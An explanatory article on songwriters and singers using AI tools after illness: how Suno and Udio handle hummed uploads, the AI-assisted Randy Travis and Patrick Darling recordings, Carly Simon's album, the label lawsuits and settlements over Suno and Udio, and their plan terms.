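Suno lets users record or upload audio. Suno's *How to Use*, a help page from before the v6 models, lists a limit of 60 seconds for free users and eight minutes for subscribers. The "Extend" option continues the recording, while "Cover" makes a new version of it in another style. Cover is better suited to turning a hummed tune into a full arrangement, because Extend would treat the humming as the opening of the song. One of the demonstrations in Suno's *How To* turns a hummed tune into R&B.

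Suno's *Ensuring Content Integrity* explains that the company checks uploads with technology from Audible Magic, a firm that identifies recordings. This is meant to stop people from uploading music they have no right to use. A songwriter humming a new tune should pass the check unless the tune closely resembles a known recording.

Since September 2026, Shulman has offered three models. Subscribers get v6, which he describes as precise and reliable, and v6-wild, which gives less predictable results. Everyone can use the faster v6-mini. Someone looking for an idea might start with v6-wild, but someone who already knows how the song should go, as Smith did, would be better off with v6.

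Users can now type requests for changes to an existing song. Shulman's examples include giving the chorus to a gospel choir, or isolating a guitar riff and building a beat around it. Suno also has an online workstation, Suno Studio, where people can start from any audio and work on it in more detail.

Editing one section at a time could save a songwriter many of the attempts that Smith needed. Suppose a song has four sections and each has a one-in-three chance of being right. All four will be right together once in 81 attempts on average. If the songwriter can keep each good section and redo only the others, it takes an average of three attempts per section, or twelve in all. Real sections depend on one another, so the saving would be smaller, but it could still be large.

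Udio lets subscribers remix an uploaded recording, extend it at the beginning or end, open it in an editor called Session, or replace a selected part with "Inpaint". The $10 plan still included uploads in November 2026, according to rgb.ir's *Udio, and the downloads that were switched off*.

Udio's "Styles" function can also take an uploaded recording, but it would be a poor choice for a hum. Udio explains that Styles borrows the instruments, vocal tone, tempo and overall sound of a reference, while Remix is meant to recreate its basic rhythm and pitches. Styles might therefore copy the sound of someone humming into a phone and lose the tune. It would be more useful with one of the songwriter's older recordings as the reference. A slider, set to 80 percent by default, controls how strongly the reference influences the result.

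When a reference has lyrics, Udio sometimes adds unwanted singing to an instrumental, in sounds that resemble language. Udio calls this "Udiolish" on its help page and suggests typing an instruction for an instrumental break into the lyrics box. Suno has a switch for instrumentals.

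## Three other musicians who recorded after illness

Smith could still sing when he made his second album, so he needed software only for what his hands could no longer do. The country star Randy Travis and the folk singer Patrick Darling lost their singing voices, and audiences have since heard new songs made with AI copies of them. Carly Simon, who also has Parkinson's, released an album in August 2026, at 83, with both her children on it.

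### Randy Travis

Randy Travis is a baritone whose first album, *Storms of Life* (1986), sold four million copies. In July 2013 he went into hospital with viral cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, and then had a stroke. He had to relearn how to walk, spell and read, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *With help from AI, Randy Travis got his voice back*. The stroke also left him with aphasia, a loss of language caused by damage to certain parts of the brain. His wife, Mary Travis, said in CBS News' *More than a decade after a stroke, Randy Travis sings again* that he knows what he wants to say but cannot get it out.

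He can still sing a few lines of "Amazing Grace" and the last "amen" of his hit "Forever and Ever, Amen". People with aphasia can often sing words they have sung hundreds of times, even when they struggle to say a new sentence, but this helps little with a new song.

In early 2023, executives at his record company, Warner Music Group, were discussing what "AI for good" might look like. Cris Lacy, who co-runs the Nashville label, proposed using AI to give Travis his voice back. Warner Music Nashville writes that the plan excited both Travis and Kyle Lehning, his producer since the 1980s. But Lehning told CBS News that it "sounded like a parlor trick". He agreed to try once he had Travis's blessing.

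Lehning chose "Where That Came From", a ballad by Scotty Emerick and John Scott Sherrill. In 2011 he had co-produced an unreleased version sung by James Dupré, a younger country singer with a similar tone. The team used Dupré's old vocal as the performance for the new record. Dupré told KRMG (2024), an Oklahoma radio station, that about two months earlier he had gone to a meeting he thought was about touring. The team played him the song there and asked whether he would work with them, so they seem to have converted his singing before asking him.

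Mary Travis told Congress in June 2024 that the label, producer, musicians, vocalists and Randy Travis were all present in the studio, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Randy Travis's beautiful baritone was lost. AI helped him sing again* (2024). This is hard to reconcile with a vocal from 2011, unless she was counting sessions more than a decade apart. The label did pay Dupré and credit him with providing a "vocal bed".

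### How voice conversion works

Voice conversion changes a recording of one singer so that it sounds like another while keeping the tune, words and timing. In *Composing for AI Voice Model Choir*, Collins calls the original recording the guide track. The software replaces its timbre, the quality that lets a listener tell two people apart when they sing the same note. People usually use voice conversion to put a famous voice on a song somebody else sang, but Collins fed the models improvised noises and sounds that weren't voices.

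Lacy hired developers in London to build a private model for Travis. Neither Warner nor Lehning has explained its design, but it probably resembles the openly published systems, which work in four steps.

The developers first need recordings of the target singer's voice alone. Lehning and Warner took 42 Travis tracks from the company's vault and removed the music. One model used all 42 vocals, which date from 1985 to 2013, and a second used 12. If the vocals average three minutes, including pauses, the smaller set is about half an hour long and the larger one about two hours.

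Software then splits each vocal into separate kinds of information. A network trained on many people's speech describes which vowel or consonant the singer is producing, perhaps 50 times a second, and discards most of what identifies the singer. A pitch tracker records the notes, and many systems also measure loudness.

In the third step, the model learns to rebuild Travis's own recordings from these streams. The streams contain his words and notes but little of his timbre, so the model has to learn to add the timbre to match the originals. With this method, the developers don't need recordings of two people singing the same song in the same way.

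Finally, the software extracts the same streams from the guide track and passes them to the model. The model adds Travis's timbre to Dupré's words and notes because that is the only timbre it has learned. If the singers' ranges are very different, the software can also move the tune up or down an octave, which keeps it in the same key. Dupré's voice was probably close enough to Travis's that this wasn't necessary.

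The converted voice keeps much of the guide singer's style. Vibrato, the regular wavering of a held note, usually runs at about six waves a second. A pitch tracker that takes 100 measurements a second records about 17 points per wave, so the converted voice wavers as the guide singer did. Breaths, slides and late entries also come from the guide track. The first version of "Where That Came From" would therefore have combined Travis's tone with many of Dupré's habits.

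The software took about five minutes to analyse the vocal, and Lehning told the Associated Press that the first result was perhaps 70 or 75 percent of what listeners hear now. Some of it was not how Travis would have sung. Lehning and the engineer Casey Wood, who had also worked with Travis for decades, changed the speed of the vibrato, slowed and relaxed some phrases, and picked the better passages from each of the two models. Neither man has said why there were two. Because a voice changes over 28 years, a smaller and more uniform set of songs might give a steadier tone, while a larger set covers more notes and vowels.

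Mary Travis said in Garden & Gun's *Randy Travis's Triumphant Comeback* that the whole job took eleven months, and pointed out that most people make an album in that time. She said about 45 vocals were sent to London, while Lehning gave the number as 42.

It is less clear how much of the work Travis directed. Lehning told CBS News that Travis was a vital part of the decisions and that having him there made all the difference. Travis struggles to speak, but he could still respond to a take by nodding or frowning, and he had four decades of experience of how his own singing should sound. But the descriptions of his role come from his wife, his producer and his label, and none of them gives an example of something he asked them to change. Warner did publish a statement in his name, in which he says he enjoyed every moment.

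### What listeners made of the new Travis songs

The recording, which the US Copyright Office later registered, came out on 3 May 2024 and entered Billboard's Country Airplay chart at number 45. A publicist's release, 117 Group's *Randy Travis Debuts on Billboard Country Airplay Chart* (2024), reported more than 3.3 million streams worldwide in the first week and called it his first appearance on the chart in nearly two decades. That is true only of his solo singles. Whiskey Riff's *Randy Travis Scores First Charting Solo Radio Single* (2024) notes that his duet with Carrie Underwood was on the same chart in 2009.

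Number 45 is a modest position, and because radio programmers choose what goes on air, the chart reflects their goodwill as much as the public's. The concerts show the public's response more directly. On tour in 2024, Dupré sang Travis's hits for two hours while Travis sat beside the band. For "Where That Came From", Dupré sang the first verse and chorus, then stepped away from the microphone, and the speakers played the AI version of Travis's voice for the second verse. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, the audience roared, according to the Anchorage Daily News. One woman who had driven five hours to attend said it made her tear up.

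These people had bought tickets to see Travis, and the show included a video explaining how the song was made. Country fans who heard the record without that explanation were more divided. Saving Country Music's *On The Beauty and Dilemma of the New A.I. Randy Travis Song* called it as close to Travis as possible, but argued that a song means something different once the listener knows he didn't sing it. The critic mainly objected that Warner had not disclosed what it was doing.

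A second AI-assisted single, "Horses in Heaven", followed on 31 January 2025 after a year of work, according to 117 Group (2025). Readers disagreed about it in the comments on Saving Country Music's *Don’t You Think This AI Bit’s Done Got Out of Hand?*. One loved the song but could hear "a robot doing an imitation", and another thought it sounded more like Travis than the first single had. Several accepted it because Travis is alive and can approve the result, and said they would object to the same treatment of a dead singer. A few didn't believe he was involved at all. Commenters on a critic's website don't represent country listeners as a whole, but Dupré also cited the singer's consent when he told KRMG why he had dropped his doubts.

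Travis has also released new music without AI. The Christmas song "Where My Heart Is" features his real voice, and Saving Country Music's *Randy Travis Has a New Song. And No, It’s Not AI* guesses that it was left over from one of his two Christmas albums.

Travis's case is almost the reverse of Smith's. Smith began with his own tune, used AI to show people how it might sound, and had musicians replace the AI audio. Lehning began with another singer's finished performance of a song by two other writers, and used AI to add Travis's voice, which no session musician could replace. "Where That Came From" would be a James Dupré record without the synthetic voice, whereas "Horizon" would still be Smith's piece without its demo, if he had found some other way to get it played.

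### Patrick Darling before the AI voice

Darling, who is from Derbyshire, moved to Bristol to study music. In 2014 he answered a Facebook post from an Irish folk group that had just lost a founding member. He sang and played banjo, guitar and melodica in nearly 400 performances with the group, which became The Ceili House Band, according to SXSW London's *Patrick Darling & The Ceili House Band w/ ElevenLabs* (2026).

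In 2021 he noticed that he couldn't tap his left foot as fast as his right. By the following April the foot was stiff and slow and he was tripping over it, which was dangerous because he worked on boats. He once went overboard at night. The weakness spread to the other leg, then to his arms, hands and voice. He recalls in the MND Association's *Meet Patrick* (2025) that doctors took up to two years to rule out other explanations.

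Motor neurone disease (MND, or ALS) destroys the nerves that control muscles. Darling has primary lateral sclerosis, a rare form that mainly affects the nerve cells running from the brain to the spinal cord. The charity says he was diagnosed in December 2023, when he was 30, while most later reports say he was 29. Levodopa can give a person with Parkinson's an hour of normal movement, but no drug does this for Darling, so he cannot wait for a good spell to record.

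Darling went on composing. In October 2025 he told the MND Association that he wrote on a laptop with special music software and gave the tabs to his guitarist, who played the music. Tabs show a guitarist which string to press at which fret. A grant from the charity had helped him buy software. He did not describe any of this as AI. It solved much of the problem Smith tried to solve with Suno and Udio, because another musician could play exactly what Darling had written. This method would suit a songwriter who thinks in notes and frets better than one who finds the chords by feel.

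It could not give him back his singing, which he has called his "biggest love".

### Building a voice from band recordings and phone videos

In 2025 Darling made a digital copy of his speaking voice with software from ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI speech and music tools. Copying his singing voice was harder because the only recordings of it were finished band tracks and phone videos, with instruments and background noise mixed in. For Travis, Warner had a vault of professional recordings.

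Richard Cave, a speech and language therapist, used software from AudioShake to separate the vocals. AudioShake's advertisement *Returning the Voice of a Singer with ALS* is the fullest description of this stage, but it gives little detail about the method. Separation programs commonly start by dividing the recording's spectrogram into cells. With about 1,000 frequency bands and 86 time steps a second, a three-minute song has more than 15 million cells.

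A neural network estimates how much of each cell belongs to the voice. If a cell has a value of 10 and the network estimates the voice's share at 70 percent, the software keeps 7. Developers train the network on songs for which they have every part on a separate track. They mix the parts, run the network on the mix to extract the vocal, and compare the result with the original vocal track.

Vocals are hard to separate when a fiddle or banjo plays the same note as the singer, which is very common in Irish folk music. Phone recordings also pick up echo from the room, and phones often adjust the volume automatically. Any mistake carries over into the next stage, since a model trained on vocals with a trace of fiddle in them may treat the fiddle as part of the voice.

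Cave used the separated vocals to build a voice clone, a model of one person's voice that can speak or sing new words. A clone needs no guide singer, whereas Dupré had to sing "Where That Came From" before software could turn it into a Travis performance. ElevenLabs' *When Humanity Meets Technology* (2026) explains that Cave and Darling used Eleven Music, the company's song generator, for the voice and developed a song around it. A generator can reproduce a particular voice if it takes a numerical description of that voice as input along with the lyrics and prompt, or if developers train it further on the singer's recordings. The company does not say which method it used.

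Darling wrote the lyrics of "Ghost of a Man I Never Met". In the BBC report *Artificial intelligence gave me my voice back*, Swallow says that Darling composed the music "using ElevenLabs". *AI helps musician sing again after he lost voice to disease*, an agency report in The Star, says much the same. Neither report explains whether he entered a tune he had already worked out or chose from tunes the software offered. Either is possible, since he had been writing out guitar parts a few months earlier.

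Darling could not hum how a line should go, because by then he spoke only a few words, with difficulty. Particle News' *AI-Recreated Voice Lets Patrick Darling Perform Live Again After MND*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, says he directed details of the singing by typing instructions through his assistive technology. No fuller report confirms this, but it is plausible because song generators take written instructions. Typing "softer on the last word" and listening to the result is closer to producing a singer's recording than to singing.

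### From the London summit to SXSW

Darling performed the song on 11 February 2026 at an ElevenLabs event in London. Nick Cocking and Hari Ma from his old band played beside his wheelchair, and a screen behind them showed the words. The company said nearly 1,000 people attended. His family was there and had not heard him sing since he lost his voice to the disease.

ElevenLabs calls this a live performance and believes it was the first of its kind. The musicians certainly played live, but it is unclear from the reports whether the software generated the singing on the spot or the team played back a vocal made beforehand. Playback is much more likely, because two people playing along need to know exactly when each line will start.

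The Star repeats a stronger claim, that the new voice was indistinguishable from the one Darling lost. Nobody has published a listening test. Darling says it "definitely sounds like me", and he is a better judge than most, though people hear their own voices partly through their skulls and often find recordings of themselves strange. His former bandmates, who played gigs with him for years, would be good judges too, but the published accounts don't quote them.

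Four months later, on 3 June, the band had a 20-minute slot at the SXSW London festival. Cave writes in *Patrick Darling sings again at SXSW London* that Darling gave the first performance of "Polish Girl with the Irish Heart" at Abbey Road Studios. But the festival's listing gives the location as "Abbey Road Studio Four @ 93 Feet East (Main Bar)", so it seems to have been an Abbey Road stage in an east London venue rather than the studios themselves. According to Cave, Darling will soon record more music at Abbey Road. AudioShake mentions plans for an album and a tour.

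Cave is a therapist, but he also belongs to the ElevenLabs team that gives free software to people who have lost their voices, so his praise of the technology is not independent. The BBC and agency reports confirm that the February performance took place and identify who played and who wrote the words. The public has to rely on Darling and on firms with a commercial interest for information about the quality of the voice and how the team made it.

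In the least promotional part of the SXSW account, Darling says he was surprised by "how physically connected I felt with it even though I was not actually singing". Smith makes no comparable claim about his demos, which he treated as messages to other musicians, whereas Darling's audience had come to hear the generated sound itself. Darling was also more severely affected by his illness. He had lost the use of his hands and his voice, so he could not have used a method that starts with humming.

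Other people with MND have since sung this way. Good News For The UK reported on 2 December that Nonhlanhla Malinga, from Ilkley in Yorkshire, and fellow choir members appear on a charity version of "Stay Another Day" with voices that AI recreated from old recordings (*Ilkley woman with MND features on charity recording using AI-restored voice*, 2026).

Brain implants may eventually let a singer control the notes directly, which typed instructions don't allow. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, use implants to pick up brain signals from people who are trying to speak, and software turns these into sound. *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a 58-year-old trained singer with ALS produced the notes of a scale by trying to sing them. A scale is much simpler than a song, the method requires brain surgery, and outside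 experts said that the system still needed testing in real time.

### Carly Simon's "Comes in Waves"

Carly Simon, who wrote "You're So Vain", told fans in an open letter in July 2026 that she has Parkinson's. *Carly Simon Says She's Living with Parkinson's Disease* (Young, 2026) includes the full letter. Surgeons had replaced both her knees and one hip because of arthritis, and she thought she had trouble walking because she was recovering slowly. Her walking got worse, and the Mayo Clinic eventually diagnosed Parkinson's. She also had surgery for skin cancer on her face, which made her reluctant to appear in public.

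The symptoms Simon describes mostly differ from Smith's. She writes about getting out of chairs, about exhaustion, and about an apathy in which "nothing inside is telling you to get up". Apathy is common in Parkinson's and distinct from sadness, and it could stop a songwriter from working even if her hands were unaffected. Simon does not say how the disease has affected her playing, but she says she is still writing and singing.

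Simon learned the diagnosis while recording the album, according to a 2026 Associated Press review that ABC News published under the title *Carly Simon's 'Comes in Waves' is a journey through love and loss*. Some of the material was much older, drawn from melodies, verses and fragments she had put away, in some cases for years, to finish when she had time. This may have suited her condition, because it's easier for a tired person to start from an unfinished verse than from nothing.

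Simon wrote and recorded most of the album at her home on Martha's Vineyard, Massachusetts, The Rock of Rochester reported. Her son, Ben Taylor, sang, played, produced and helped write the songs. Her daughter, Sally Taylor, sang and made the artwork for the first single, "Howl". Hot Press' *Carly Simon announces first album of original songs in 18 years* (2026) also lists as contributors the producer Paul Samwell-Smith and the late rapper John Forté, who made one of his last recordings for the album. David Spencer and Frank Filipetti, another old colleague, worked on the production. "Four in the Morning" is by Simon's late friend Judy Belushi.

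Carly Simon released *Comes in Waves*, a 12-track album, on 14 August (Grateful Web, *Carly Simon Returns with Comes In Waves*, 2026). Most of the tracks are new, but one is a remastered version of "Share the End", a political song from decades ago. The Associated Press gave the album three stars out of five. Its critic wrote that Simon no longer hits all the notes of her best-known records but still has her gift for taking hold of a melody, and that the production softened the songs too much. In *Carly Simon*, a Spanish review, Martínez (2026) heard some roughness in her voice but no particular wear. Parkinson's and her age, 83, could each account for some of the change.

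Neither Simon's letter nor these two reviews mention AI, so there is no known AI contribution to compare with Smith's. Someone may still have used it, since recording software now includes many AI functions that musicians rarely think to mention.

The clearest difference between Simon and Smith is where and with whom they worked. Simon writes that some days she cannot get going, while on others she has more room to think and work. With a studio at home and a producer in the family, she could presumably leave a song until a better day. Smith had to be in Nashville when the players were, and his arm loosened for ten minutes. He had human help too, including a cousin who learned all his guitar parts for the first album, but he did not have colleagues from a career of more than fifty years, as Simon did.

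| Musician | What illness took | What AI supplied | AI sound in the result? | Who controlled the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Smith | Most of his guitar playing | Demo arrangements | No, according to Smith | Smith, with the producer Matt Rollings |
| Randy Travis | Singing and most speech | The timbre of his voice, added to Dupré's singing | Yes, the lead vocal | Warner started it and Lehning led the editing, with Travis's approval |
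| Patrick Darling | Singing, playing and nearly all speech | A singing voice and an unknown share of the music | Yes, the lead vocal | Darling, with Cave and ElevenLabs' software |
| Carly Simon | Mobility and energy | Nothing reported | Not reported | Simon, with her son and other producers |

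## The lawsuits over Suno and Udio and what the settlements mean for users

The models that filled in the chords and instruments on Smith's demo were trained on other people's recordings. On 24 June 2024, Sony, Universal and Warner sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York, alleging that both companies had used unauthorized copies of the labels' recordings to train the models. Warner has since settled with both companies, and Universal has settled with Udio. Sony is still suing both companies, Universal is still suing Suno, and no American court has decided whether the training was legal.

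So far the settlements have mattered more than the lawsuits to people who make demos, because they changed what users may do with a finished song.

### What the labels alleged and what Suno admits

The labels could not see the training data in 2024, so they based their argument on the songs that Suno and Udio generated. They entered prompts describing the style and period of well-known hits, and some of the generated songs closely resembled the originals, such as Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". Udio had disclosed little about its training data. David Ding, then its chief executive, told Music Ally that it included "a large amount of publicly available and high-quality music", according to *From Clip to Composition*. Hasnath reported that both companies denied infringing copyright and said they wanted to work with the music industry.

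PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) summarises an October court filing in which Suno admits that it trained its models on millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free program that saves sound and video from websites. Suno denies that this was unlawful and accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

### The fair-use argument

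American law allows some copying without the copyright owner's consent under a doctrine called fair use. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

Suno argues that it copied the recordings in a back-end process that the public never sees, to make a new product. Courts have accepted similar arguments. In 1992 an appeals court let the game company Accolade copy Sega's software to learn how to make compatible games, because Accolade needed the copies to get at the parts that copyright doesn't protect. A music model also learns things nobody owns, such as how a bass line tends to move in a country song.

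Suno has another advantage against record labels because they are suing over recordings rather than the underlying songs. The owner of a recording cannot stop someone from imitating its sound in a new recording that doesn't reuse the original audio. If that makes the generated songs lawful, Suno can argue that the copies it made for training took nothing the labels were entitled to sell. This argument is much weaker against songwriters and publishers, who own the melodies and lyrics.

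The labels can answer that Suno copied entire recordings for profit, and that people use its output for the same purpose as the originals, to listen to music. They also argue that generated songs dilute the market. Streaming services pay rights holders largely from a shared pool, so each play of a generated track reduces everyone else's share, even if the track resembles no particular record. Suno also now pays Warner for training data, which makes it harder to argue that licences were impractical.

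Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about dilution in June 2025, in cases about AI models trained on books. William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing works. Vince Chhabria thought dilution would often defeat a fair-use defence, but the authors in his case hadn't produced the evidence. Both rejected the idea that authors lose a market whenever an AI company trains without paying them, because then almost any fair use would become unlawful once somebody offered a licence. Alsup also held that training did not excuse keeping a library of pirated books, which is a problem for a company that took its audio from YouTube.

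Dilution is probably a stronger argument for music than for books because the shared royalty pool makes the loss easier to measure. The labels would still have to show that people play generated songs instead of theirs. Smith never released his demo, so it took royalties from no one, but the court has to judge Suno's copying for its whole business rather than for one sympathetic customer.

### The cases in December 2026

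The first case against Suno covers 560 recordings. In August 2026 the labels added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*. YouTube uses a "rolling cipher", regularly changing code that a player must solve before it can fetch a media file. Section 1201(a) of US copyright law forbids breaking a lock on access to a work, but different rules apply to a lock that only prevents copying, so the court has to decide which kind the cipher is. The labels could win on this point even if the training itself turns out to be fair use.

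Universal and Sony filed a second suit on 18 September over another 60,202 recordings. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) explains that Judge F. Dennis Saylor had told them to bring a parallel case for these recordings instead of adding them to the first. US law generally sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If the court counted every recording separately, the second case alone could cost Suno between $45 million and $9 billion. Awards near the maximum are rare, but $9 billion is well above the company's $5.4 billion valuation.

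On 30 October, Suno asked Saylor to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). He had said in August that a pause was possible. He also gave the parties until 22 June 2027 to file motions that could decide the first case without a trial, so a fair-use ruling is unlikely before the second half of that year. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) had given summer 2026 as the expected date for a ruling.

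In New York, Sony is the only major label still suing Udio. Moon (2026), in *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*, reported a second suit in July. It covers 30,000 tracks, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again*, and Sony filed it after the court refused to let it expand the first. Udio also claims fair use. On 1 December, Judge Jeannette Vargas gave Udio until 18 December to give Sony a sample of its prompt and output logs, which record what users typed and what the software made for them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The order doesn't specify whose prompts the sample will include or whether it will include their names, which may matter to anyone who has uploaded an unreleased song.

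On 31 July the Munich Regional Court ruled against Suno and for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) called it a landmark case. German law has specific exceptions but no general fair-use defence, so the ruling is of little help in predicting how Saylor will decide. A regional court is also only the first level in such a case, and a higher court may disagree.

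Suno faces several other claims, most of them filed since the summer:

| Who is suing Suno | What the claim concerns | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Independent artists | Training on their recordings | Proposed class action, June 2025 |
| Koda, a Danish royalty society | Copyright | Sued in Copenhagen, November 2025 |
| Round Hill Music, a publisher | Copyright; it puts possible damages at $1 billion or more | Sued Suno and the data firm Bright Data, August 2026 |
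| Jason Isbell and three other artists | Use of their names and likenesses | Proposed class action, September 2026 |
| SOCAN, a Canadian royalty society | Copyright | Filed in the Federal Court of Canada, September 2026 |
| Owners of rights to Elvis Presley and Eminem tracks | Copyright | Sued in November 2026 |

The last row comes from *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026). All of these claims are against companies, not songwriters who hum into Suno, but those songwriters would be affected if a court ordered the service to shut down or pay billions.

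### What the settlements changed

Universal and Udio announced their settlement on 29 October 2025. They planned a licensed platform for 2026 and said that Udio's existing generator would stay available in the meantime inside a "walled garden", with fingerprinting and filters, as PPC Land reported. In practice, songs made on Udio have to stay there. Warner later settled with Udio too, and Udio has signed licences with Merlin, which represents independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt.

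Warner's settlement with Suno followed in November. Suno agreed to launch licensed models in 2026, retire the old ones and restrict downloads, according to the press release on Barchart. But Suno kept downloads for paying customers, and its chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, has argued for "open studios, not walled gardens".

Both agreements focus on export because the labels fear generated songs on streaming services more than songs that people play for themselves. Some users have mass-produced tracks, uploaded them there and collected royalties from artificial plays. Smith only needed to export a guide for a few musicians, but download restrictions apply to him as well as to fraudsters.

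It is less clear how much of the money will reach musicians. The American Federation of Musicians, a union whose members include session players, sued Warner and Universal in June 2026 over the AI settlement money, Tech Times reported. Suno shares revenue with its licensing partners, which decide how to distribute it.

### Making a demo on Suno

Smith's method still works on Suno, which has invited users to "hum a melody" since it published *A Whole New Level of Creative Control* in June 2025. Uploads can now be longer, but new download limits, announced in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026), have applied since 3 September 2026. The table combines those limits with prices and upload allowances from *All Suno Plans & Pricing*, a page by the price tracker CostBench that was last checked in November.

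| | Free | Pro | Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $0 | $10, or $8 if billed yearly | $30, or $24 if billed yearly |
| New songs | About 10 a day | About 500 a month | About 2,000 a month |
| Longest upload | 8 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Downloads | 7 in total | 20 a month | 60 a month, unlimited from Suno Studio |
| Commercial use | No | Yes | Yes |

The caps apply only to downloads, so rejected attempts don't count toward them. If Smith wanted demos for all eight tracks on an album and needed 150 attempts for each, he would generate 1,200 songs but need to download only eight. He could make them in three months on Pro or one month on Premier, for $30 either way.

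Editing could use up more downloads. If he combined the opening from one attempt with the bass from another in ordinary recording software, each source song would count as a download. According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, all the stems of one song count as a single download, and downloading the song again doesn't count. A songwriter who builds demos out of many fragments would do better with Premier, because it includes Suno Studio, which has no download cap. Subscribers can also buy extra downloads.

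Musicians can hear a demo without downloading it, because sharing by link remains unlimited on every plan. Smith could also have played the song from his phone in the Nashville studio. Players recording remotely, as some did for his first album, would need a file. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*, Suno's terms prohibit recording or ripping a song, so users aren't allowed to get around the cap by recording it with a second phone. The company also reserves the right to mark files with their plan and download status.

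Suno's free plan is a poor fit for an album that will be sold, because Suno grants commercial rights only for songs that a paying subscriber has downloaded. A songwriter who plays a demo to a band isn't selling it, but the band may copy a bass line or chord sequence from it onto the record. A careful songwriter would therefore pay for a month and download the version the musicians work from. Even then, Suno's *What rights do I have with a paid subscription?* warns that commercial rights do not guarantee copyright protection.

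Users also give Suno a permanent licence to what they upload, and the terms allow the company to train models on it. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the user data used for v6 consisted of preferences between pairs of generated songs and did not include uploaded audio. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks terms of service, recorded in May that the licence was non-exclusive, so a songwriter could still record and sell an uploaded tune. Songwriters who don't want an AI company to keep an unreleased melody can work on it with a human musician instead.

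Smith avoided the download caps because he finished his album more than three months before they took effect. Demos made with the retired models can still be played, but any new version will be made with v6 and may sound different.

### Making a demo on Udio

Udio subscribers can still upload a hum and generate arrangements from it, but downloads remained disabled in August 2026, according to rgb.ir. When users complained about the change in 2025, Udio let them save their existing songs for 48 hours, according to AI Musicpreneur, which reported that the old terms, including full ownership and commercial rights, still apply to those files. Any Udio demo that Smith downloaded before that window closed should be unaffected.

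Udio's Standard plan costs about $10 a month for 2,400 credits and its Pro plan about $30 for 6,000, roughly the same as Suno's prices. The longest song length listed in Udio's help centre is 130 seconds, so a four-minute demo also needs an extension.

Smith could still play a Udio arrangement from his phone or laptop for musicians in the same room, but he could not send the file to players elsewhere. Udio's commercial terms are also worse than Suno's. Sacra's *Suno Leads on Commercial Ownership* says that Udio ended users' ownership of generated songs as part of the Universal settlement, so a songwriter would need to read the terms closely before a band recorded a Udio arrangement for sale.

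Even this partial use may not last. Universal and Udio were still developing their licensed platform in September, and fan remixes are a different product from a generator that starts with a melody hummed by any user.

### Generators trained on licensed music

Suno now presents its software as the licensed option. It trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and user data, according to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*. The licensed recordings come from Warner, BMG and participating artists and labels at the distributor Believe. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, told Music Business Worldwide that these recordings include nothing from Universal or Sony.

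In Warner's case, "licensed" means that the company chose which music to hand over, but not necessarily that every singer or session guitarist on those recordings agreed. Licensing also doesn't settle questions about Suno's earlier models. Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models* cites a 2026 leak showing that Suno had scraped decades of music and podcasts from YouTube, Deezer and other platforms to train them.

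Universal and Sony dispute the claim for v6 as well. In their second suit, they argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train it on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno's preference data could connect v6 to the disputed recordings. Users who picked the better of two songs before September were comparing the old models' output, so v6 may have inherited something from those recordings without being trained on them directly. The court hasn't reached the new question of whether that would infringe anyone's copyright.

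ElevenLabs, whose software Darling used, also says its music generator uses licensed training data, according to Sacra. In September, ElevenLabs (2026) announced an agreement with Universal for a new platform where fans will remix and mash up songs by participating artists. ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) notes that the platform has no release date and will be separate from the company's existing generator. Spotify is building a similar tool for covers and remixes. Both tools start from existing songs that someone owns, so they don't help a songwriter who needs a guitar part for a new tune.

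Stability AI's Stable Audio is closer to what Smith needed. The company trained version 2.0 on a licensed library from the stock-music seller AudioSparx. Users could upload a short instrumental recording and extend it to about three minutes. It might have suited "Horizon", which needed no singer, but the 2024 version may have treated a hum as the opening of the piece, as Suno's Extend option does.

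Moises Studio, a set of AI tools for musicians, also accepts uploaded recordings. *Guilt-free AI?* (McEvoy, 2026) describes it as trained on licensed data, but also asks how musicians can tell which such claims to trust. The free plan allows five uploads a month and subscribers have no limit, according to *I'm a Free user and I can't upload more than 5 songs*. A musician can therefore try it with a hummed recording on the free plan, but it may not produce a usable arrangement.

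For a songwriter who wants to repeat Smith's method today, Suno's Pro plan is the most practical choice because it is known to turn a hum into a full arrangement and lets the user export it. Anyone who objects to how Suno trained its earlier models could try Moises or Stable Audio first, but will probably have to do more of the arranging themselves.

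## What other musicians object to

Many musicians would object to Suno and Udio even if the courts found that the companies had trained their models legally. They expect generated songs to cut their royalties and take work from studio players, and some worry that songwriters who rely on the software will stop learning their craft. Some disabled artists dislike hearing disability used to defend AI.

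### Diluted royalties

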